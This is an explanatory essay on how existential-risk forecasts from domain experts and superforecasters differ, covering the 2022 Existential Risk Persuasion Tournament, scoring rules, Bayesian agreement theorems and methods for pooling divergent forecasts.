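# Do Experts and Superforecasters Agree About Existential and Catastrophic Risks?

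## Who forecasts catastrophe, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of existential and catastrophic risk are estimates of the probability that, by a stated date, humanity will die out or a disaster will kill a large part of it. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly asked for such estimates from experts on these risks and from "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other things. The two groups' estimates can differ widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament.

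Asking which group is right, or splitting the difference between them, assumes that there is one correct figure and that all the forecasters were trying to estimate it. That may be so, but it needs an argument, and the argument depends on who the forecasters are and what they mean by a number such as 0.38%.

### Superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2011 the team competed in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Five university-based groups each recruited volunteers and tried to produce the most accurate probabilities for the same geopolitical questions.

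Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project chose its best forecasters. It started the first year with 2,246 participants, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests; 76% were US citizens and 83% were men. The project randomly assigned them to different kinds of training and ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market). After a year it placed the 60 top performers, five from each experimental condition, in five elite teams of twelve. The project calls them the top 2%, although the quota of five per condition means that a good forecaster in a strong condition could be left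 out.

It repeated the exercise every year. Among two thousand people, some will do well by luck, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that several experts they consulted expected the "supers" to fall back towards the average. But the same people kept their lead the following year.

Superforecasters were good at a fairly specific kind of question. They forecast, for example, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and whether a lethal clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers 78 years, nearly 280 times the average. The case for consulting superforecasters on extinction therefore rests on their general habits, such as starting from how often similar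 things have happened and revising that estimate as news comes in. Hadshar concedes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike those of the past.

*Superforecaster* originally meant an individual. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the criteria for the term vary between studies, and recent work on AI forecasting tends to use it for the pooled prediction of a group of skilled forecasters, which is harder to beat than a typical member's own forecast.

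### Domain experts

Researchers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a risk, regardless of their forecasting record. Experts face no equivalent of the 2% cut for superforecasters, so who qualifies depends heavily on what the organisers count as knowledge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and is quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, got the impression that a respectable publication on AI, nuclear, climate or biological catastrophe was enough. McCluskey felt as well informed about AI risk as the experts taking part in the same discussions, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant saw only a small fraction of the others. "AI expert" may therefore mean someone who builds AI systems or someone who studies their possible effects on the world, and the division between experts and superforecasters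 is less sharp than the labels suggest.

Experts in a subject are also not necessarily good at forecasting it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, says its respondents have no unusual forecasting ability that its organisers know of.

Experts can claim to understand mechanisms. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for tournaments of this kind, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) expected generalists to predict more accurately. They suspected that specialists would be better at naming the early warning signs that ought to change a forecast, but would also predict too many events that suited their theories and be slow to notice when events contradicted them. These were conjectures, made in advance by researchers who had spent years studying superforecasters, but they help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing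 "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, speaks of two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". A virologist may know whether an engineered pathogen could spread but have little feel for the difference between 3% and 0.3%, while a superforecaster may judge such probabilities well but know little virology.

### Which catastrophe, and whose number

In most of these studies, a *global catastrophe* is an event in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The XPT's extinction questions counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

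An *existential catastrophe* includes extinction, but also a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gave many people their first estimates of these risks, defines it more broadly still, as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". A plague that killed 15% of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If 100,000 people survived a disaster and their descendants never rebuilt, that would be an existential catastrophe, but the XPT would not have counted it as extinction. Hadshar points out that Ord's estimates also run to 2120, while the tournament's run to 2100, so the two are not directly comparable.

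Studies usually report the median, the answer of the middle forecaster, because a few extreme answers can greatly distort a mean. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 40%, their mean is 8.5%, far higher than four of the five answers, while their median is 0.4%. But a median doesn't show how unsure the middle forecaster is or how widely the other answers vary. It can also rest on few people. Twenty-nine AI experts answered the extinction question, so their median of 3% is the fifteenth answer in order of size. The superforecasters' median comes from 88 people.

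### What a probability forecast asserts

Some risks can be estimated from past frequencies. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million, based on deaths between 1970 and 2007. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so its probability expresses how strongly someone believes that it will happen, given the evidence. Mill and Keynes were among those who doubted that unique events have probabilities at all. A common reply is that every event is unique in some respect, and that even a frequency depends on which class of cases one counts.

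Stating a forecast as a number prevents misunderstandings about how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds.

### Calibration and scores

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare the probabilities in each group with the share of events that happened.

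A forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. Suppose it rains on half of all days in a town. One forecaster says 50% every morning. Another, who has a barometer, says 90% on half of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains after nine in ten of the 90% forecasts and one in ten of the 10% forecasts. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, even though they disagree every day.

The *Brier score* separates them. For a yes-or-no event it is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. In the rainy town the first forecaster averages 0.25 and the barometer's owner 0.09. (The Good Judgment Project used a version that adds the squared gap for "yes" to the squared gap for "no". This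 doubles every score for a yes-or-no question, so that its scale runs from 0 to 2.)

The average Brier score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. It is zero for both forecasters here. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the days when rain is likely from the days when it is not. The barometer's owner scores 0.4² = 0.16 on resolution, and the other forecaster scores zero. Variability depends only on the questions. If a share b of the events happen, variability is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 in a town where it rains on half the days.

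This last term makes scores hard to compare. In a drier town, where it rains one day in ten, someone with no barometer who says 10% every morning also scores 0.09. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses a similar pair of climates and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events differ. A superforecaster's Brier score on elections and wars therefore cannot simply be ranked against a biologist's score on disease outbreaks.

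The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and all other scores are negative. The 70% forecast earns ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, the sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes.

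Both scores are *strictly proper*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. If someone believes the probability of an event is p but reports q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25.

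For rare events, however, the two scores behave very differently.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.0009 | −3.51 | −0.030 |
| 0.38% | 0.992 | 0.00001 | −5.57 | −0.004 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

If the right probability is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%, the expected penalty for this error under the Brier score is about 0.0007, a fifteenth of the penalty for saying 60% when the right figure is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the first error is nearly twice that for the second. *The problem with the Brier score* points out that if an event has a 1% probability, a forecaster who calls it impossible will on average get a better Brier score than one who says 2.5%, though most people would think the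 second forecast a decent attempt and the first a failure.

Karger and colleagues recommended logarithmic scoring for existential risk. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, they can recover from the Brier penalty but not from a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous, according to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021).

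Researchers also disagree about whether a score should penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, since underestimating a threat to everyone seems worse than overestimating it. Karger and colleagues think it should, because forecasters ought to report what they believe and policymakers can then decide how much caution to add. They present unequal treatment as giving up proper scoring. That seems hasty, since *Who has the best probabilities?* notes that a score can be proper and still treat "true" and "false" events differently.

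All of these rules need an outcome, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If 0.38% were exactly right, we would expect about one occurrence in 263 comparable cases, but the twenty-first century is only one case.

### The assumption of a common truth

The outcome will be 0 or 1, but forecasters near the median in the XPT gave probabilities in between. People who complain that 3% is too high usually mean that it is higher than the *best-supported probability*, the one that the available evidence justifies, rather than higher than the outcome. The assumption of a *common ground truth* is that there is a single best-supported probability and that all forecasters are estimating it. On this assumption, if two forecasters differ, at least one has made a mistake or lacks information that the other has.

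The rain forecasters disagree only because the first one lacks the barometer, so sharing it would end the disagreement. Different information is a much less obvious explanation when two people have read the same papers on AI and still disagree about how far the history of earlier technologies is a guide. Yet several ordinary practices assume that disagreement comes from different information.

Averaging forecasts can reduce error. If each forecast equals the true figure plus an independent error, the errors tend to cancel, and if they are of similar size, the average of n forecasts has about 1/n of the variance of a single one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes this argument when it suggests that the average of many noisy predictions may still be fairly accurate. It adds that the wide spread of answers limits how many respondents can be close to the truth. Both points assume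 that respondents were forecasting the same event. If they understood the event differently, averaging would still reduce the variance, but the result would not estimate the figure the question asked for.

The Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts on the scale of odds, then raised the result to a power estimated from data. A power above 1 moves the pooled forecast towards 0 or 1, on the reasoning that people who each hold part of the evidence know more together than their average shows. This has a large effect on forecasts of rare events. Pooled odds of 1 to 99, raised to the power 1.5, become about 1 to 985, which turns a probability of 1% into one of 0.1%. A tenfold cut makes sense only if the forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence about the same quantity.

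Calling a group biased also relies on this assumption, because a biased group is one whose forecasts fall systematically to one side of the truth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites indications of a pessimism bias among people with high estimates of catastrophe, along with other evidence, and judges the superforecasters' figures "more likely to be true". Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, was more cautious in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, suggesting that superforecasters might know too little or that experts might overrate the danger. Either explanation needs a baseline for judging the forecasts. If the only baseline is the other group's median, calling a group biased means only that the groups differ.

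Finally, some hope that debate will narrow the gap. Tetlock and colleagues argued that tournaments should depolarise forecasts faster once the evidence begins to favour one side decisively, since people who refuse to update lose reputation. That is a reasonable expectation for questions that close within a year or so. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) apply a version of this argument to the long run, holding that lasting disagreement would be puzzling among Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities methodically as evidence comes in. But forecasters answering a question about 2100 will have no decisive result to update on for decades, and whether argument alone should bring two careful people together in the meantime depends on what they believed at the start.

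## When forecasters should agree, and on what

### The outcome and the evidence

The probability a forecaster should give depends on the evidence they have, though the outcome does not. An engineer who has seen an AI company's unpublished results and a superforecaster who hasn't may both be justified in their forecasts even if they give different probabilities. The assumption of a common truth therefore concerns what the two should believe after sharing what they know. If their combined evidence supports a single probability, they can converge on it. If it supports several, the average of their forecasts is a compromise between opinions and doesn't estimate anything.

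### Whether the evidence fixes one number

Bayesians think a rational person starts with a *prior*, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence, and revises it into a *posterior* as evidence comes in. They disagree about whether only one prior is rational.

Objective Bayesians think forecasters with the same evidence should agree. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* discusses the principle behind their view, the Uniqueness Thesis: if a fully rational person takes some attitude to a claim, anyone with the same evidence who takes a different attitude is less than fully rational. On this view, each body of evidence supports one right probability of extinction by 2100, even if nobody can calculate it.

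Subjective Bayesians allow people to hold many different priors, provided that each prior is coherent and is updated properly. Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that tastes differ between people but resist treating probabilities the same way, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. If priors are like tastes, 3% and 0.38% can both be rational estimates from the same evidence.

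Lederman also describes a moderate position, that particular groups share a prior about particular subjects, as scientists with the same training might. This could well be true of forecasters. If AI experts learned one way of thinking about the future and superforecasters learned another, each group's median would be a meaningful estimate, but an average across the two groups would not.

Other philosophers doubt that the evidence supports any exact number. They represent a rational opinion by a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1% to 5%. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart borrow the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between two readings of such a set. On one reading, the person has an exact probability that nobody has measured precisely. On the other, the opinion itself is indeterminate. The second reading matters more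 here, because two forecasters with the same opinion might pick different points in the range when they have to give a single number on a questionnaire.

Believers in radical uncertainty reject even the range. In their 2022 plan for tournaments, Karger and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which holds that surprises dominate history and that forecasts soon become no more accurate than chance as they reach further ahead. They call the objection constructive because it prompts researchers to find out how far ahead people can predict, and they argue that tournaments would be worth running even if that were only one to five years. This is a fair defence of short-range questions, but it gives no reason to think the evidence supports any particular figure for 2100.

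### Aumann's agreement theorem

If there is only one rational prior, rational people share it. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. *Common knowledge* means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and have not explained their reasons.

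Suppose Ann and Bob both start by giving a dam a 1% chance of failing this year. Each then privately reads a different, independent sensor. Each sensor is right ten times in eleven, so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by ten and an all-clear divides them by ten. Ann sees an alarm, which raises her odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or a 9.2% chance. Bob sees an all-clear and falls to 0.10%. They then tell each other only their new estimates. Each can infer what the other saw from whether the other's estimate rose or fell from 1%. The two readings cancel, so both return to 1%.

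Reaching agreement usually takes more than one exchange, which is why the theorem requires common knowledge. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Bob estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or is 9. The number is 1. Ann says 1/3, which rules out 7–9. Bob then says 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6, because he would have said 0 for either. They have now heard each other's estimates and still disagree. Ann then repeats 1/3. If her group were 4–6, she would now know that the number was 4 and say 1, so Bob concludes that it is in 1–3 and changes his estimate to 1/3.

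Both examples rest on more than the two premises in Aumann's statement. Bob has to know which prior Ann started from, and that she updates correctly. Lederman identifies four hidden premises. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes's rule, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Natural ways of weakening any one of these premises allow people with the same prior to go on disagreeing openly. Lederman uses this to defend the Uniqueness Thesis against the objection that jurors and scientists who have argued for years still differ without seeming irrational. Open disagreement between experts and superforecasters therefore does not prove that their priors differ.

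### How much conversation agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two honest Bayesians with a common prior can probably bring their estimates within ε of each other after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Aaronson had expected agreement to require an impossibly long conversation. For forecasters to come within one percentage point of each other, ε is 0.01 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so they would need to exchange about a page of text, ignoring the constants that the formula leaves out.

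Aaronson also gave a procedure by which people with limited computing power could imitate the ideal conversation, but the time each person's calculation takes is exponential in 1/ε⁶. For a gap of one percentage point, 1/ε⁶ is a trillion. Aaronson concedes that the procedure is impractical, and it is hopeless for forecasts as small as those of extinction.

Aaronson offers a simple way to tell that real people are not having the conversation the theorem describes. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It may be 85% or 95%, but she cannot predict whether it will be above or below her own. But an AI expert who gives a superforecaster a high estimate of extinction risk expects the superforecaster's next estimate to be lower.

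For extinction forecasts, the common prior is the most doubtful premise. Forecasters who publish their numbers and argue about them for months can reach at least rough common knowledge of each other's forecasts, and a few pages of argument should be enough to convey what matters. But before looking at any particular fact about AI, a forecaster has to decide how far the record of earlier technologies applies to a new one and how much to trust a long chain of plausible reasoning, and people differ on both. If Ann had started at 20% and Bob at 0.12%, they could have exchanged their sensor readings, seen that the readings cancelled out, and returned to 20% and 0.12% with no more evidence to share.

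Karger and colleagues suggest that disagreement also lasts because forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the risk of embarrassing feedback is remote. This bias is hard to distinguish from a difference in priors, because a person who stubbornly ignores a piece of evidence gives the same forecasts as one whose prior attached little weight to it.

### Why evidence may not bring them together

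David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, the opinions of two people with different priors will merge if they keep receiving the same evidence. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with two people who start with different beliefs about the bias of a coin and watch the same flips. They eventually give similar probabilities to every event concerning the remaining flips.

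For example, suppose two people are estimating the chance that a coin lands heads. One starts as if they had already seen one head and one tail, and the other as if they had seen one head and 99 tails, so their initial estimates are 50% and 1%. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, their estimates are 50% and 45.5%. After 10,000 flips with 5,000 heads, they are 50% and 49.5%.

The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means that if one person gives an event zero probability, the other must too. Priors of 1% and 99% meet this condition, but the guarantee fails if one person rules out something to which the other gives one chance in a million. Nielsen and Stewart think this assumes a great deal of initial agreement. They also point out that the theorem guarantees only that each person will assign probability 1 to their opinions merging.

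Forecasters who call extinction unlikely but not impossible give it a probability above zero, so evidence can change their forecasts, but they lack the repeated observations that would bring those forecasts together. Suppose one forecast of extinction by 2100 is 3%, another is 0.38%, and each spreads the risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022. The probability of surviving the first ten years is 99.61% on the first forecast and 99.95% on the second, so surviving them would shift the odds between the two forecasts by about a third of one percent. Even survival to 2100 would shift the odds by less than 3%.

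News about AI might be much stronger evidence than another year of survival, but shared news can also widen disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election with two candidates from each party. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the other gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert believes the party has nominated its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 1/3, while the second believes it has nominated its stronger one and raises its chance to 2/3. Both have followed the rules of Bayesian reasoning. Two people's forecasts move in opposite directions whenever one thinks the news is more likely if the event will occur and the other thinks it is more likely if the event won't. News that AI systems had begun to design their successors could easily have this effect if one forecaster saw it as a step towards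 losing control and another thought it would help with safety research.

### Where priors come from

Subjective Bayesians may be content to leave matters there. But if two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, and knowing the cause may undermine the prior. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) turns this thought into a formal argument. The economist imagines each person having a *pre-prior*, q, which covers both the events in the world and the priors that everyone might have ended up with. To be consistent, person i's prior pᵢ for an event E must be what the pre-prior gives once i learns who received which prior:

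q(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

The right-hand side contains only i's own prior. So once i takes that prior into account, i must regard everyone else's prior as irrelevant to whether E is true.

Hanson's example is two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. If one of them accepts that their priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, then the equation requires the two priors to be the same. To go on disagreeing, each must believe that their own prior came from a process that tracked the truth, and that the other's did so only to the extent that it resembled their own. Genes cannot justify that belief, because even if optimism is inherited, a sister and brother get their genes through the same random process, which has no connection with the size of the universe.

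Temperament alone is a poor reason for a superforecaster to stay calm about AI or for an expert to stay anxious. Both groups can offer better support for their views. The Good Judgment Project selected superforecasters for their accuracy, a process that tracks the truth, at least for questions that resolve within months. Experts have years of study, but that gives them information they could share rather than a better prior. People already worried about AI are also more likely to study it, so experts' concern may partly predate their expertise.

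Aaronson accepts that some priors are more rational than others but doubts that only one is rational. Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without coming to believe it. This seems to describe people accurately, but it doesn't answer Hanson's question about whether they are justified.

### Bias, information and noise

Theorems about ideal reasoners can't show how much of an actual disagreement is error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful tool for estimating this, a statistical model fitted to the Good Judgment Project's data. In the model, a forecast reflects partial information about the truth, plus bias and noise.

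Satopää and colleagues explain information, bias and noise with two tosses of a fair coin. The event is that both land heads, so a forecaster who knows nothing more should say 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. This variation is *information*, because it is correlated with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% before any toss, which shows *bias*, a systematic error in one direction. Another forecaster mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one and also says 50% or 0%. This variation is *noise*, because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

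The general model adds up every signal that bears on an event, including signals that will appear only in the future, into a quantity Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster has a reading of it, Z, and, with the variance of Z\* set to 1:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The forecaster converts Z into a probability, unaware of the bias and noise. With full information (a value of 1), an unbiased, noise-free forecaster could predict every outcome with certainty.

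Satopää and colleagues compared untrained individuals with superforecasters on 140 geopolitical questions, 30 days before the answers were known. A positive bias means expecting too much change from the status quo.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Average Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for the rest. This evidence suggests that their discipline matters more than their ability to pick up subtle clues that others miss, which earlier writers praised.

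Their average forecasts fell too low in roughly the last ten days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying to win. Someone who believes 5% but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score nearly every time and a much worse one occasionally. Because those questions had only days left to run, this pattern is weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, but it is a reason not to take very small numbers from tournament winners entirely at face value.

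The model cannot be used to determine whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate about extinction, because estimating bias requires outcomes from many events. Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". But the model can help narrow down why the groups disagree. Random errors largely cancel in the median of a reasonably large group, so noise can explain why individual forecasts vary widely, but most of a large gap between two group medians must come from different information, biases or priors.

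### What averaging removes

Let x₁ to xₙ be forecasts with average x̄, and let θ be whatever they are supposed to match, either the outcome or the best-supported probability. Each error xᵢ − θ is the sum of xᵢ − x̄ and x̄ − θ. Squaring these sums and averaging over the forecasters makes the cross term vanish, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging gives

(x̄ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − θ)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

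The crowd's squared error is therefore the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the forecasts, so it can never exceed that average.

The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but it can be much larger than that of the best one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptical group's forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, which average to 10.06%. If no catastrophe happens, the average squared error of the two forecasts is 0.0200. Subtracting their diversity (the variance between them) of 0.0099 gives the combined forecast's error, 0.0101. The sceptics' own error is only 0.0000014, so averaging avoids the risk of picking the worse forecast but gives up the accuracy of the better one.

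Nor can averaging correct an error that everyone shares. If each forecast equals θ + b + eᵢ, where b is a common bias and the eᵢ are independent errors with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

Suppose that all forecasters share a bias of two percentage points toward overestimating a risk, and that each also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of five points. One forecaster then has an expected squared error of 4 + 25 = 29. The average of a hundred forecasts has an expected squared error of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 4. The shared bias raises every individual's error but not the diversity of the forecasts, so averaging does not remove it.

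The tournament data support this. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improved geopolitical forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more of the crowd's information. Averaging the forecasts of experts and superforecasters can cancel bias only if the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts.

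### Pooling 0.12% and 20%

Forecasts can also be combined by taking the geometric mean of their odds instead of a plain average. The odds corresponding to 0.12% are 0.0012 and those corresponding to 20% are 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%, compared with 10% from the plain average.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate when one of the two forecasters has the right view of the world and nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to be right, the probability is half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. The larger number rightly dominates, because a one-in-two chance that the risk is 20% already makes the overall risk at least 10%. Even if the sceptics cut their figure a hundredfold, the mean would barely change.

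The geometric mean suits forecasters who are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. With this method, the same hundredfold cut would reduce the answer to 0.17%. If a single forecaster said zero, the pooled answer would be zero.

The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both groups learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. With geometric pooling, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 36% and pooling first gives 53%. The results differ because the evidence should also change how likely each forecaster is to be right. The one who said 20% had more reason to expect the evidence, and an average that keeps the weights equal ignores this.

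Neither rule adds up evidence that forecasters hold separately. The example of the two sensors on the dam shows this clearly because its correct answer is known.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 9.2%, Bob 0.10% (one alarm, one all-clear) | 4.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Ann 9.2%, Bob 9.2% (two alarms) | 9.2% | 9.2% | 50% |
| Sceptical group 0.12%, concerned group 20% | 10% | 1.7% | Unknown |

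When both sensors sound, Ann and Bob already give the same figure, but it is far too low, because each alarm multiplies the odds by ten and the two together multiply them by a hundred. The Good Judgment Project raised pooled odds to a power, which roughly corrects for forecasters having separate evidence. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, cite earlier research in which experts' forecasts needed less of a push toward the extremes than other people's, and in some cases the best adjustment moved forecasts the other way. Researchers choose the power that would have scored best on resolved questions. No questions about human extinction have resolved that way, so choosing a pooling rule means deciding in advance why the forecasters disagree.

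### Disagreement between peers

Forecasters who find that others disagree have to decide whether to change their own forecasts. Philosophers call people *epistemic peers* if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. Many think that peers who disagree should move towards each other. If two equally careful people add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, both should become less confident, and it would be silly for either to prefer their own total just because it is theirs. David Christensen (quoted in Nielsen and Stewart) reasons that a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has misread the original evidence. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (quoted in Econlib 2015) go further and call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". On this view, someone who hears a number without the reasons should still give it weight.

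Nielsen and Stewart object that this assumes the same evidence can support only one rational conclusion, which they say their examples disprove. If two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence, their disagreement is no sign that either made a mistake. Unlike the restaurant bill, which has one correct total, extinction risk may not have one correct probability.

The other reply is that experts and superforecasters need not accept each other as peers. A superforecaster can point to a record of accuracy and ask whether the expert has one. An expert can answer that the record comes from short questions about politics, which favoured people who expected little to happen, because the status quo changed in only about 19% of the events that Satopää and colleagues analysed. Someone who expects AI to break with the past will give little weight to skill at predicting continuity.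 Both sides should at least judge reliability on grounds independent of the disputed number. An expert who dismisses superforecasters because 0.38% is absurdly low has assumed the conclusion. But of the independent grounds, forecasting record favours superforecasters and knowledge of the subject favours experts. Reciprocal scoring cannot show which group is closer to the outcome, because it tests how well forecasters predict another group's median.

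Doubting the other side's reliability rarely justifies ignoring its forecasts completely. Suppose the sceptical and concerned groups each give the other's estimate a tenth of the weight. If they average probabilities, the concerned group's estimate falls from 20% to 18%, while the sceptics' estimate rises from 0.12% to 2.1%, more than seventeen times the original figure. If they average the logarithm of the odds instead, the concerned group's estimate falls to 12.8% and the sceptics' rises only to 0.20%. So even after the sceptics agree to give the other group some weight, their estimate differs by a factor of ten depending on how they average.

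## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Choosing how to average the forecasts of experts and superforecasters requires guessing why they disagree. FRI designed the XPT to have them try to resolve the disagreement themselves. From June to October 2022, it asked 169 people to estimate the probabilities of various catastrophes, put them into teams, and offered prizes for accuracy and for good arguments. If the two groups differed mainly because each knew things that the other didn't, months of discussion should have brought their forecasts closer together.

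In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger traces the project to the summer of 2021. COVID-19 had made pandemics an urgent subject, and many people were citing Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*. Other estimates existed, but their definitions of harm from AI ranged from annoyance to extinction. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions so that any disagreement would be about the same event.

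The events the tournament asked about are extreme. Astral Codex Ten notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history killed enough people within five years to count as a catastrophe in the tournament. In their 2022 plan for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues imagined a nuclear and biological war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. A toll of 600 million would still be below the tournament's 10% threshold.

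### The participants

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate change. The other 15 were generalists who studied long-run threats to humanity. Some summaries swap the totals for superforecasters and experts, but the numbers of experts in each field add up to 80. FRI approached university departments, companies and organisations concerned with existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two analysts sorted the hundreds of applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

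The experts ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI laboratories to graduate students. In a later summary of the biological results, FRI counted fourteen people as biorisk experts, eight of whom were graduate students. The number of experts in each field was also small.

FRI recruited the superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. This group's membership may also have been a little loose, since one participant later wrote that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster by mistake.

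### From private forecasts to mixed teams

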